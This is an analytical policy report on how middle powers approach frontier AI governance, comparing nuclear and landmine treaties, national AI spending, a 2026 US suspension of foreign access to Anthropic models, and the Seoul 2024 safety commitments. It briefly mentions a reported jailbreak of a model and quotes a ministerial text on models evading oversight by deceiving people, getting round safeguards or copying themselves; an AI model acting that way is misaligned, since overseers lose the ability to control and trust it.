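Royds (2000), in *Middlepowerism in the Post-Cold War Era*, writes that Axworthy saw the landmine ban as a high-profile issue on which Canada could lead. The ban did little to weaken Canada's military, but it annoyed the United States, an important ally. American officials resented the deadline, and the organisers refused to make exceptions for the United States, which wanted to keep mines in Korea. Alliance pressure is therefore an unlikely motive. Humanitarian conviction is a much more plausible alternative to status, and it certainly motivated the campaigners who supplied governments with expertise and publicity.

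Royds doubted that the method would work again, because landmines had mattered little to most states' national security and Washington had underestimated the coalition. Later events have supported the first reason. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. These states valued mines on the Russian border more than their good standing in the treaty.

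The treaty influenced the United States for a time, even though the country never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for more than two decades the United States produced no new mines, used them in one isolated incident and transferred banned types only to Ukraine. In December 2025 the US defence secretary ordered a looser policy.

### What turned ambition into brokerage

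Sweden, Canada, and the pair of Argentina and Brazil each strengthened an agreement or brought others into one. Four conditions might explain why their ambitions led them to do this.

| Case | Prestige without the weapon | Equal obligations | Verification | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, test ban | Some, as a voice for the "have-nots" | Same ban, but five states kept recognised arsenals | Monitoring and inspections | Nothing on its main demands |
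| France, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not needed, since it kept its weapons | No, in France's favour | None for its arsenal | Not needed |
| Sweden, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, from disarmament diplomacy | No, to Sweden's disadvantage | International inspectors | Cheap reactor fuel and access to missiles |
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes, from enrichment and submarines | Yes | Each inspected the other | Exchange of technology |
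| Canada, landmines | Yes, from leading the ban | Yes | Mostly states' own reports | Campaigners' expertise |

Every successful case had both an alternative source of prestige and some form of side payment, although Canada's was expertise from campaigners, which helped with the negotiations rather than compensating for a loss. India also had an alternative source of prestige, so that alone was not enough. India lacked an equal bargain, or compensation for accepting an unequal one as Sweden did. The cases are few and all famous, so this is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a rule.

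Side payments can be promises. In 1995 South Africa acted as a broker, winning support for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a package of principles that included a test ban by 1996 and further efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. Members adopted the package and the extension without a vote, so opponents didn't have to endorse the extension openly. But the promises were weak. China carried out a nuclear test four days after the conference ended, and France resumed testing that September.

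Disagreements over verification limited what negotiators could ban. Around 1960 the United States wanted as many as twenty on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and later came down to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which needed no inspections, and testing moved underground.

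### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments own their nuclear warheads, but a government that agrees to limit frontier AI has to impose the limit on companies, and the AI middle powers have little authority over the most important ones. The landmine treaty could do some good without the great powers because every state that joined stopped using its own mines. A similar AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly every frontier developer.

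Inspectors can in principle count warheads, but model weights are harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them. Chips are a better target for controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. However, controlling chips works only as long as the best models need enormous amounts of compute. More efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make it less useful. Even if inspectors found all the chips, they would still have to work out what the chips were computing.

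The commercial stakes are also higher in AI. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil could give up the bomb and still sell electricity from their reactors. But an AI model that earns money by writing software may also help an attacker break into a bank, so limiting the danger could reduce revenue. When a government refuses a safety agreement, profit is therefore a stronger rival to status as an explanation than it was in any of the older cases.

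India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to AI almost unchanged, because it concerned who may have a technology rather than how the technology works. An AI agreement that exempted developers who had crossed a threshold by a certain date would repeat the treaty's 1967 cut-off. Applying the same tests to every developer would be easier to defend, though latecomers could still complain if the leaders kept models that nobody else was allowed to build.

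The Swedish bargain may also have a counterpart in AI, where a supplier could offer chips, rather than enriched uranium, cheaply to countries that accept safety rules. Sweden had also wanted self-sufficiency, until the low American price made it look extravagant. The offer would appeal less to a government that wants sovereign AI because it fears the supplier will one day cut it off.

The landmine withdrawals suggest that states may abandon commitments that required little sacrifice at first. A middle power might accept a cap on frontier models while its own companies are far below it, then leave when one of them gets close. The five states that left the landmine treaty had to give only six months' notice.

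## What Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India want from AI, and what they have spent

Five states have left the landmine treaty, and a government might one day leave an agreement capping frontier models in the same way. Whether it would depends partly on how close to the frontier it hopes to bring its own companies. Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India all describe their AI plans in grand terms, but some of those plans have little to do with building a frontier model.

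### Claims to a rank and claims to a role

Korea has the clearest aim. Lee Jae Myung promised in the 2025 presidential campaign to make Korea one of the world's "top three" AI powers, and his government kept the slogan after he won. This ambition is strictly positional, since the United States and China hold the first two places and only one is left. Lee's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, has since described the goal more loosely. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, quotes him as wanting Korea to "join the leading group", which several countries could do at once.

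Japan's cabinet adopted an AI Basic Plan in December 2025 that aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ministers tend to shorten this to the most "AI-friendly" country. Japan could meet this goal even if every office used American models, and it could do so by keeping its rules lighter than every other country's. The goal therefore gives Japan a reason to resist strict safety rules even though it has no frontier developer to protect.

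French ministers talk more about dependence than about rank. In an interview covered by RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, argued that losing access to American models would help Europe "reduce its technological dependence". A European alternative succeeds if European customers can fall back on it, whatever its rank. The French position still involves some rivalry, because Europe probably has room for only a few large AI companies, and France would like Mistral to be first among them.

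The UAE wants to be among the world's leading AI countries by 2031. The first of the eight objectives in its national strategy is to build a reputation as an AI "destination". With this objective, the UAE comes close to openly asking for status. It is also trying to attract foreign business.

India talks more often about the role it wants to play in AI than about its rank. Its 2018 national strategy presented the country as an "AI garage" that would build cheap, practical systems for developing countries with similar problems. At the G7 summit in June 2026, according to the prime minister's website, PMIndia, Narendra Modi promoted a "human-centric" vision of AI based on inclusivity, security and public good. Indian ministers also care about rankings. When the head of the International Monetary Fund put India in a second tier of AI countries at Davos in January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw immediately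 objected and cited a Stanford ranking that placed India third, a position Korea holds on a different list.

### Budgets, announcements and working chips

Announced AI spending totals often combine grants with loans, private money with public, and this year's purchases with options for the next decade. The table lists promises separately from capacity that was usable on the date given.

| State | Public money | Announced | In place |
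|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the proposed 2026 budget, three times the 2025 figure | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for the government and four companies (October 2025) | Models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, which passed the first round of a state-backed contest (January 2026) |
| Japan | More than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for AI and chips up to fiscal 2030 (November 2024) | Advanced chips from a new manufacturer, Rapidus, in 2027 | About 6,100 Nvidia H200 chips in a public supercomputer, ABCI (January 2025) |
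| France | About €2.5 billion from the France 2030 investment plan | €109 billion, mostly private, at the Paris summit (February 2025) | Mistral's models, and about 1,450 Nvidia H100 chips added to a public supercomputer, Jean Zay (2025) |
| UAE | No single budget; money goes through state-linked companies such as G42 and MGX | A data-centre campus of 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi (May 2025) | Chips equal to about 21,500 older Nvidia A100s in Microsoft's data centres (November 2025) |
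| India | About 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years (March 2024) | Several domestic language models | About 38,000 chips that start-ups can rent at a subsidised price (late 2025) |

The figures in these columns measure different things. Japan's total goes largely to chip factories and includes loans and guarantees as well as subsidies. Korea's figure covers one year, and much of it pays for factories and public offices to adopt AI. France's €109 billion reflects investors' hopes for French nuclear electricity more than what the French state will give up.

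The computing capacity already in place is small by frontier standards. American developers train models on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, while the public machines in Japan and France have a few thousand each. The gap in private funding is similar. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch company ASML, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round the following February. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities by itself, and the figures in the table are consistent with that.

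Korea comes closest to using public money to buy a place in the AI race. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, and planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. The contest was meant to reward technology developed by Korea itself. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, an early favourite, after it emerged that Naver's model relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ha, who once ran Naver Cloud's AI centre, admitted in August that the government needed to review whether the project "remains viable". Nam reports doubts about how the ministry tests the models, how the winning models will be used and whether they can compete abroad. The government's willingness to air doubts suggests that it cares about more than appearances.

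### What the American deals require

All five countries rely on American chips and, for the most demanding work, on American models. Most have signed agreements with the United States about that supply.

The UAE's deal came first. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, where G42, an Emirati technology company, is building a 1-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. According to the White House's summary of the deal, the UAE's commitments included aligning its national security rules with American ones, so that chips did not leak to China, and building or financing data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to G42, on condition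 that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements.

G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to win American trust, so the UAE did make concessions to get its chips. But the conditions concern who can use the chips, and don't require anyone to test the models that run on them for dangerous abilities or to stop training if a model fails.

Japan and Korea signed technology agreements with the United States on consecutive days in October 2025. Each provides for the American testing centre, CAISI, to work with the Japanese or Korean AI safety institute on measurement and standards. They also commit the governments to "pro-innovation" AI policy and to promoting exports of American AI systems, and the Korean text includes reducing burdens on technology companies. Both are memoranda rather than treaties. Either government could later cite its agreement to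 justify objecting to a strict international rule, although a government that already wanted light rules would object without it.

Japan and Korea have promised to invest larger sums in the United States in return for lower American tariffs. Japan promised $550 billion and Korea $350 billion. One of the first Japanese projects, announced in February 2026, was a gas-fired power station in Ohio, costing about $33 billion, to supply data centres.

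In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and computing capacity. Japan and Korea signed its declaration at the start, the UAE joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. France was not among the founding members. The members promise to protect sensitive technology and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, by which they mainly mean China. The declaration is not binding and places no limits on what developers train or release.

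Pax Silica offers states that want status a place in a club of trusted partners. Four of the five countries had joined by the spring of 2026, but they learned in June that membership gave them little protection.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The dispute concerned two models from the American company Anthropic. Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and Fable is a version with stronger safeguards, meant for the general public. In April Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for open release and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), this scheme, called Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did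 not name. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had access, but most other governments did not.

Those governments wanted to join, and some approached Washington as well as the company. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, on 12 May that access would come within two weeks. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) records her announcing three weeks later, on 2 June, that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had joined, as the two finance ministries had agreed, and that both sides had coordinated the timing of the news. The Korean members were the state internet security agency, SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and a few others. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026)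 reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries altogether.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

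The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, or a way to get round the model's safeguards, for Fable. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that new releases would nearly stop across the industry if every developer had to withdraw a model over a finding like this. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

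Other explanations soon appeared. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable. The news site Semafor reported fears that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also raised security worries with senior officials before the order, according to Japan Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. None of these accounts mentions a complaint about Japan, Korea or any other ally. The allies lost access because the order did not distinguish them from rivals.

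Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after a government cybersecurity review, according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* (30 June). It is unclear how much choice OpenAI had. Winter-Levy writes in one place that the government barred the release and in another that it "appeared to strong-arm" the company. Washington then lifted both restrictions, and Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

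The cutoff was brief, but that only partly reassured other countries. Fortune (2026) noted that Washington had for the first time used its power to cut foreigners off from American AI, which some Europeans called a "kill switch". Officials had warned of such a switch before, but only as a hypothetical.

### How the five governments reacted

Japan treated the cut-off as a problem between allies. Katayama asked the United States for an explanation, according to EFE's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). She had apparently also written on X that the understanding between the two finance ministries still held, because a reporter asked her about the post at a press conference on 16 June, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. A few days later the government published a draft revision of its six-month-old Basic Plan. Japan Herald's *Japan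 to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* says the draft promises closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, with models like Mythos in mind. That change shouldn't be credited to the cut-off, because Mythos had been worrying Japanese officials since April. The market responded faster than the government. Tokyo's Sakana AI launched a model that it positioned as an alternative to the unavailable ones, according to Constantin's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026).

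Korea's first response was cautious. A science ministry official quoted in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) said the government was still "verifying the facts" and discussing its options with the Office of National Security. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, wanted Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a partner the United States needed too much to cut off. He thought that replacing the leading models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult, and that the national model project was more useful for training the industry.

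Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that by July the government had sped up work on a Korean model for defending critical infrastructure because of fears about access. At the end of August Ha warned that export controls could return at any time and that unequal access to leading models could cause "gaps in national capabilities". He concluded that Korea had to be able to make frontier models itself.

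Lee promised a place in the top three a year before the cut-off, so fear of losing Mythos cannot explain that promise. The cybersecurity model looks much more like a reaction to the cut-off, and it would make sense even for a government with no interest in rankings. Counting all Korean spending after June 2026 as status-seeking would therefore overstate the ambition.

France was hosting the G7 at Évian that week, and Emmanuel Macron used the summit to look for a way round the ban. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with other leaders and the heads of AI companies about giving access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, so that they could strengthen their defences. Macron also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any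 moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

Macron's comments on safety were more sympathetic to Washington than the headlines suggested. SecurityWeek quotes him as calling it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, although he found their reaction "strictly nationalist". According to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026), he also called for more effective regulation to keep such models away from authoritarian governments, and insisted that countries could achieve this only by cooperating. That could be the start of a safety proposal, but in practice the trusted-partner scheme was about access to the models. The G7's joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity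 and jobs, and Stargardter reports no new limit on developers. Macron did work for an agreement, but France would have been one of the first to benefit from it.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a similar case. According to The National (2026), she described American models and European industry as complementary, with Europe as a leading market for industrial AI. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described the cut-off as a boost to Europe's plans for technological independence. European leaders wanted to keep buying American AI while depending on it less. That position is reasonable, but it weakens any threat to stop buying American AI as well as any promise to continue.

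Modi, a guest at the summit, told the session on AI that "democratic countries must have access". By that test, India, Japan, Korea and France would have access, but the UAE would not. The test also fits badly with India's claim to speak for the developing world, much of which is not democratic. The suspension hit India when it was already Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes calls to rely more on open-source models and proposals for a $5 billion fund for Indian AI, about four times the original budget of the government's AI programme. Proposals of that size are easy to make in the week of a crisis, and it is too early to count the money as spending.

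There is less evidence about how the UAE's government reacted. It was more exposed than the others in one respect, because it had built its plans around hosting an American company. Nine days before the order, a Chatham House article used the UAE as its example of a country that gains from siding with one superpower, because the UAE's deal with OpenAI included nationwide access to a chatbot. The article also warned that picking a side would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

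The cut-off also made it harder for the United States to offer chips or model access in return for accepting safety rules. When it offered Sweden cheap enriched uranium, Sweden could believe that deliveries would continue as long as it kept its side of the deal. In June 2026 Japan and Korea lost access to the models overnight, even though they had kept their side, as far as anyone has said publicly. Future offers will be worth less to them unless they include some protection against a sudden US reversal.

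### What the money does to the frontier

Spending on AI speeds up the race if it directly advances the best models or gives the companies that build them something they lack. None of the five governments has yet advanced the best models directly. The companies in Korea's contest, Mistral and the makers of India's language models all trail the leading American companies, and most of India's programme is meant to spread the use of AI. Its subsidised chips let a start-up in Bengaluru build a service in Tamil or Kannada, but they don't help anyone train the next model like Mythos.

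The UAE is the clearest case of the second. Besides building for OpenAI, it has invested in leading American laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) through MGX, a state-backed fund. MGX was also one of the four original equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States.

The UAE probably speeds up frontier development, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. Advanced chips are scarce, so a chip installed in Abu Dhabi would often otherwise have gone to a data centre in, say, Texas, in which case the UAE has only moved the computing. But developers also struggle to find enough electricity, and a host that can connect a gigawatt quickly lets them use their chips sooner. Many other investors were eager to fund these companies, so MGX's investments probably added less than their face value. OpenAI may also use the Abu Dhabi site mainly to answer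 users' questions, although this would free chips elsewhere for training.

Korea contributes more to the frontier through its memory chips than through its national model project. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the best AI processors need, and American developers would notice within weeks if supplies stopped. The two companies export this memory for profit, and would sell as much as they could even if Korea had never announced its target of ranking third in AI. The target still matters for diplomacy. Lim advised using the chips to secure access to American models, and a country that follows this advice will find it awkward to threaten to cut off those exports for the sake of a safety agreement.

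Japan's motives are even more mixed. The Ohio power station should help American data centres, but Japan agreed to the investment under threat of tariffs. SoftBank owned roughly a tenth of OpenAI at the end of 2025, but that was a private investment, not a state one. The chipmaker Rapidus is a better example of state ambition. If it succeeds, it will become one of very few companies able to make the most advanced chips, and it could ease a shortage that now slows everyone down. A chip-based inspection system would then need Rapidus's cooperation too, though this might be only a small complication because Japan is a close American ally.

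France is mostly building capacity for its own companies and for whoever rents space in its data centres. If those tenants are American AI laboratories, the effect of France's spending will look more like that of the UAE's. It is too early to say whether this will happen, because investors have not yet turned the €109 billion into working sites.

Models that trail the frontier can still matter for a safety agreement. Korea's cybersecurity model might be able to hack a bank even if it never comes close to the best American one. If the Korean government finishes its model, an agreement restricting dangerous hacking abilities would, for the first time, limit something Korea owns.

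## Seoul 2024: what governments and companies promised and what they delivered

In May 2024, the Korean and British governments asked companies to promise not to release models whose dangers they could not control. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, including two from Korea, two from the UAE and one from France. Governments also made promises there. Most summit promises are hard to check afterwards, but the companies' promise had a deadline and required them to publish a document, so outsiders can see fairly well who kept it.

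### Two government texts

The Seoul summit started from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had agreed at Bletchley Park six months earlier. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models did not do what people intended. They promised to study these dangers together but left each government to choose its own policies, and they set no limit on how dangerous a model could be.

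The Seoul summit produced a leaders' text and a ministers' text. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Korea and Singapore) and the EU agreed to the leaders' Seoul Declaration on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported creating AI safety institutes, which an annex proposed linking in an international network. The declaration named no specific danger and only took note of the companies' promises.

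The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement. Seventeen of these countries had not joined the leaders' Declaration: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UAE. The leaders' group looks like an extended G7, so India and the UAE were probably missing because they had not been invited rather than because they objected to the text.

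The ministers were a larger and more varied group than the leaders, but they were much more specific about severe risks. They recognised that a model could help terrorists or other non-state groups to make or use chemical and biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE therefore endorsed a description of loss of control that went well beyond anything in the leaders' text.

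The ministers promised little in Seoul. They acknowledged a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had no such models. The ministers' most concrete plan was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

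The text governments produced in Seoul was more specific than the Bletchley one, but China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, did not sign it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and joined the second day's discussions on safety. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, were also absent from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

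The ministers' statement had sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They wanted to make AI resources easier to obtain for small companies, start-ups and universities, and to include developing countries in joint research and discussions. They agreed that everyone should share the benefits of AI fairly. But no government promised another any chips or money, so India, which sees fair access to compute as part of AI safety, got only sympathetic wording.

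### What Korea added and what it gained

The Bletchley text had already mentioned innovation and developing countries, but in Seoul both became headline goals equal to safety. Before the summit, Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity" in a joint article (Ramage, 2024, *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*). Without the negotiators' drafts, it is hard to know which government wanted which goal.

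Some of the additions suited Korean industry. The ministers encouraged the use of low-power AI chips, and Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to share successful examples of them. Using these chips could reduce AI's energy use and also help Korea, which exports chips. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, argued for safety on commercial grounds, saying that safe products would last longer in the global market.

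Korea also held an AI Global Forum on the second day, where fourteen companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* lists Naver, Samsung, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research among them, along with American companies such as OpenAI and Google. They promised to work with safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. The pledge gave more Korean companies a part in the summit but did not commit any of them to withholding a model.

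Ramage describes Korea as an "important facilitator". The Korea Economic Institute, where he works, is a registered agent of a Korean state research body, so one would expect a friendly assessment. Still, Korea clearly gained standing. Although it is not in the G7, its president co-chaired a virtual session that included the leaders of every G7 country, and the participants agreed to a declaration named after Seoul. They also supported the code of conduct for AI developers from Japan's Hiroshima process and looked forward to the summit in France.

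In return, Korea promised to set up a safety institute, which was a real but modest burden. It also deserves part of the credit for a clear advance on the Bletchley declaration, which had neither risk thresholds nor a matching promise from companies. Korea's share is uncertain, though, because Britain had started the series of summits and co-hosted this one. There is also no sign that Korea won over a reluctant government.

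### The companies' promise, clause by clause

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, nine of the original sixteen signatories were from the United States, including OpenAI and Google. The others were Naver and Samsung from Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the UAE, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu from China. No Japanese or Indian company signed.

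The text, as the UK government announced it, has eight clauses. Most of them leave the company a good deal of discretion.

| Clause | What the company promises | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | It chooses the tests and decides whether to use outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain them with examples, and monitor how close its models are | Each company sets its own thresholds |
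| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights | There is no minimum level of protection |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all | It judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough |
| V | To keep investing in better tests and safeguards | It decides how much to spend |
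| VI | To give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources | It decides what is enough |
| VII | To report publicly on all this, and share more with its home government | It can withhold details that would add to the risk or expose sensitive business information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all" | It can answer that they do not |

Clauses II and IV are the core of the promise. A company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It would then test for that ability and stop if its safeguards were inadequate. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, explains that the threshold has to come first because safeguards against weapons or serious cyberattacks can take a long time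 to prepare. A company that sets its threshold after seeing the test results can also choose one that its model does not exceed.

Each company had to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. It could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

No outside body had the power to check the frameworks or punish a company that ignored its own. Governments already had reason to worry that companies would not keep their promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's safety institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

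### The signatories from Korea, the UAE and France

Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, an American watchdog, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet at least one part of the commitment, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists the published documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That list and the companies' own documents show the following for the Korean, Emirati and French signatories.

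| Company | Safety framework | Thresholds for severe risks | Evidence of later testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | June 2024, rewritten in July 2026 | A rule against deployment in 2024, but no measurable threshold; neither in 2026 | A safety review of one new service |
| Samsung | Only for AI that runs on its devices, announced in February 2025 | None | A general testing process, without results for named models |
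| G42 | February 2025 | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Unclear |
| TII | None by December 2025 | None | None under a framework |
| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | None | None under a framework |

Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* reported on Naver's first framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the summit. In an English version that August, Naver (2024) divided the main dangers into loss of control and misuse. For loss of control, it aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. The sixfold rule set when to run a test, but not what result should stop a release. The rules for misuse were closer to the Seoul promise. Naver sorted systems by purpose and need for safeguards, with an instruction not to deploy those in the worst combination.

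Two years later, Naver replaced all of this with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which focuses on services such as search and shopping rather than the models behind them. Naver sensibly pointed out that its services now combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. It had also set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board has the final say on safety.

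But Naver has dropped the quarterly tests for loss of control and the instruction not to deploy. A service in the new top risk category needs an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver now concentrates on protecting people's lives, their economic interests and their right to fair treatment, and sets no threshold for helping someone build a weapon. The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their approach if they gave reasons. Naver explained its shift to services, but not why that shift required dropping the rules for the most dangerous models.

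Neither framework records a completed quarterly test, so it is unclear whether Naver ever ran one. There is some evidence that the company uses the new process. Lee So-hyun (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver applied it to its AI Tab service from design to launch.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is only five pages long. It describes testing the AI on the company's devices for problems such as toxicity, bias and inaccuracy, and having staff attack its models to find weaknesses. If they find a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. These measures are reasonable for a phone, but they don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, and Samsung sets no threshold at which it would stop. On its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, Samsung says that announcing the framework helped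 to fulfil the Seoul AI Business Pledge, but it doesn't mention the stricter commitments it had signed the day before the pledge.

G42 followed the structure agreed in Seoul more closely than either Korean company did. *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (The National, 2025) reported on its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline. The framework sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities, with four levels of safeguards for releasing a model and four for protecting its weights from theft. The company also claimed in its PR Newswire announcement to have thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but its website lists autonomy only as a possible later addition.

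G42 promised annual outside reviews and a transparency report, which would show whether it uses the framework. It is unclear whether G42 has tested its later models against the thresholds. The Seoul commitments cover only a company's own models, so they place no duty on G42 for what OpenAI trains or runs in the data centre G42 is building for it in Abu Dhabi. That project will probably affect frontier AI far more than any model G42 makes.

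TII, the Abu Dhabi research institute behind the Falcon models, had published no safety framework by December 2025, according to METR. This failure is more telling than a private company's would be, because TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and the UAE did not need to persuade or regulate it. In the summit press release, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, had also reaffirmed the institute's commitment to releasing its language models openly. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so one that releases its models openly has more reason to decide beforehand what would be too dangerous to release.

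Mistral makes the same kind of open release and also missed the deadline, although it was the leading AI company in France, which hosted the February 2025 summit. It has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked it last of nine developers, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3, and recommended that it publish a full safety framework. The exact score shouldn't carry much weight, because the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and Mistral didn't answer its survey. The missing framework is easier to verify, and METR's list doesn't include one from Mistral either.

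Mistral replied that the index penalises open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that customers can add the safeguards they need, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Openness lets independent researchers examine a model, but it also lets customers who want to misuse the model leave the safeguards off. Mistral's argument does not justify its failure to publish the thresholds it promised when it was already known for open models.

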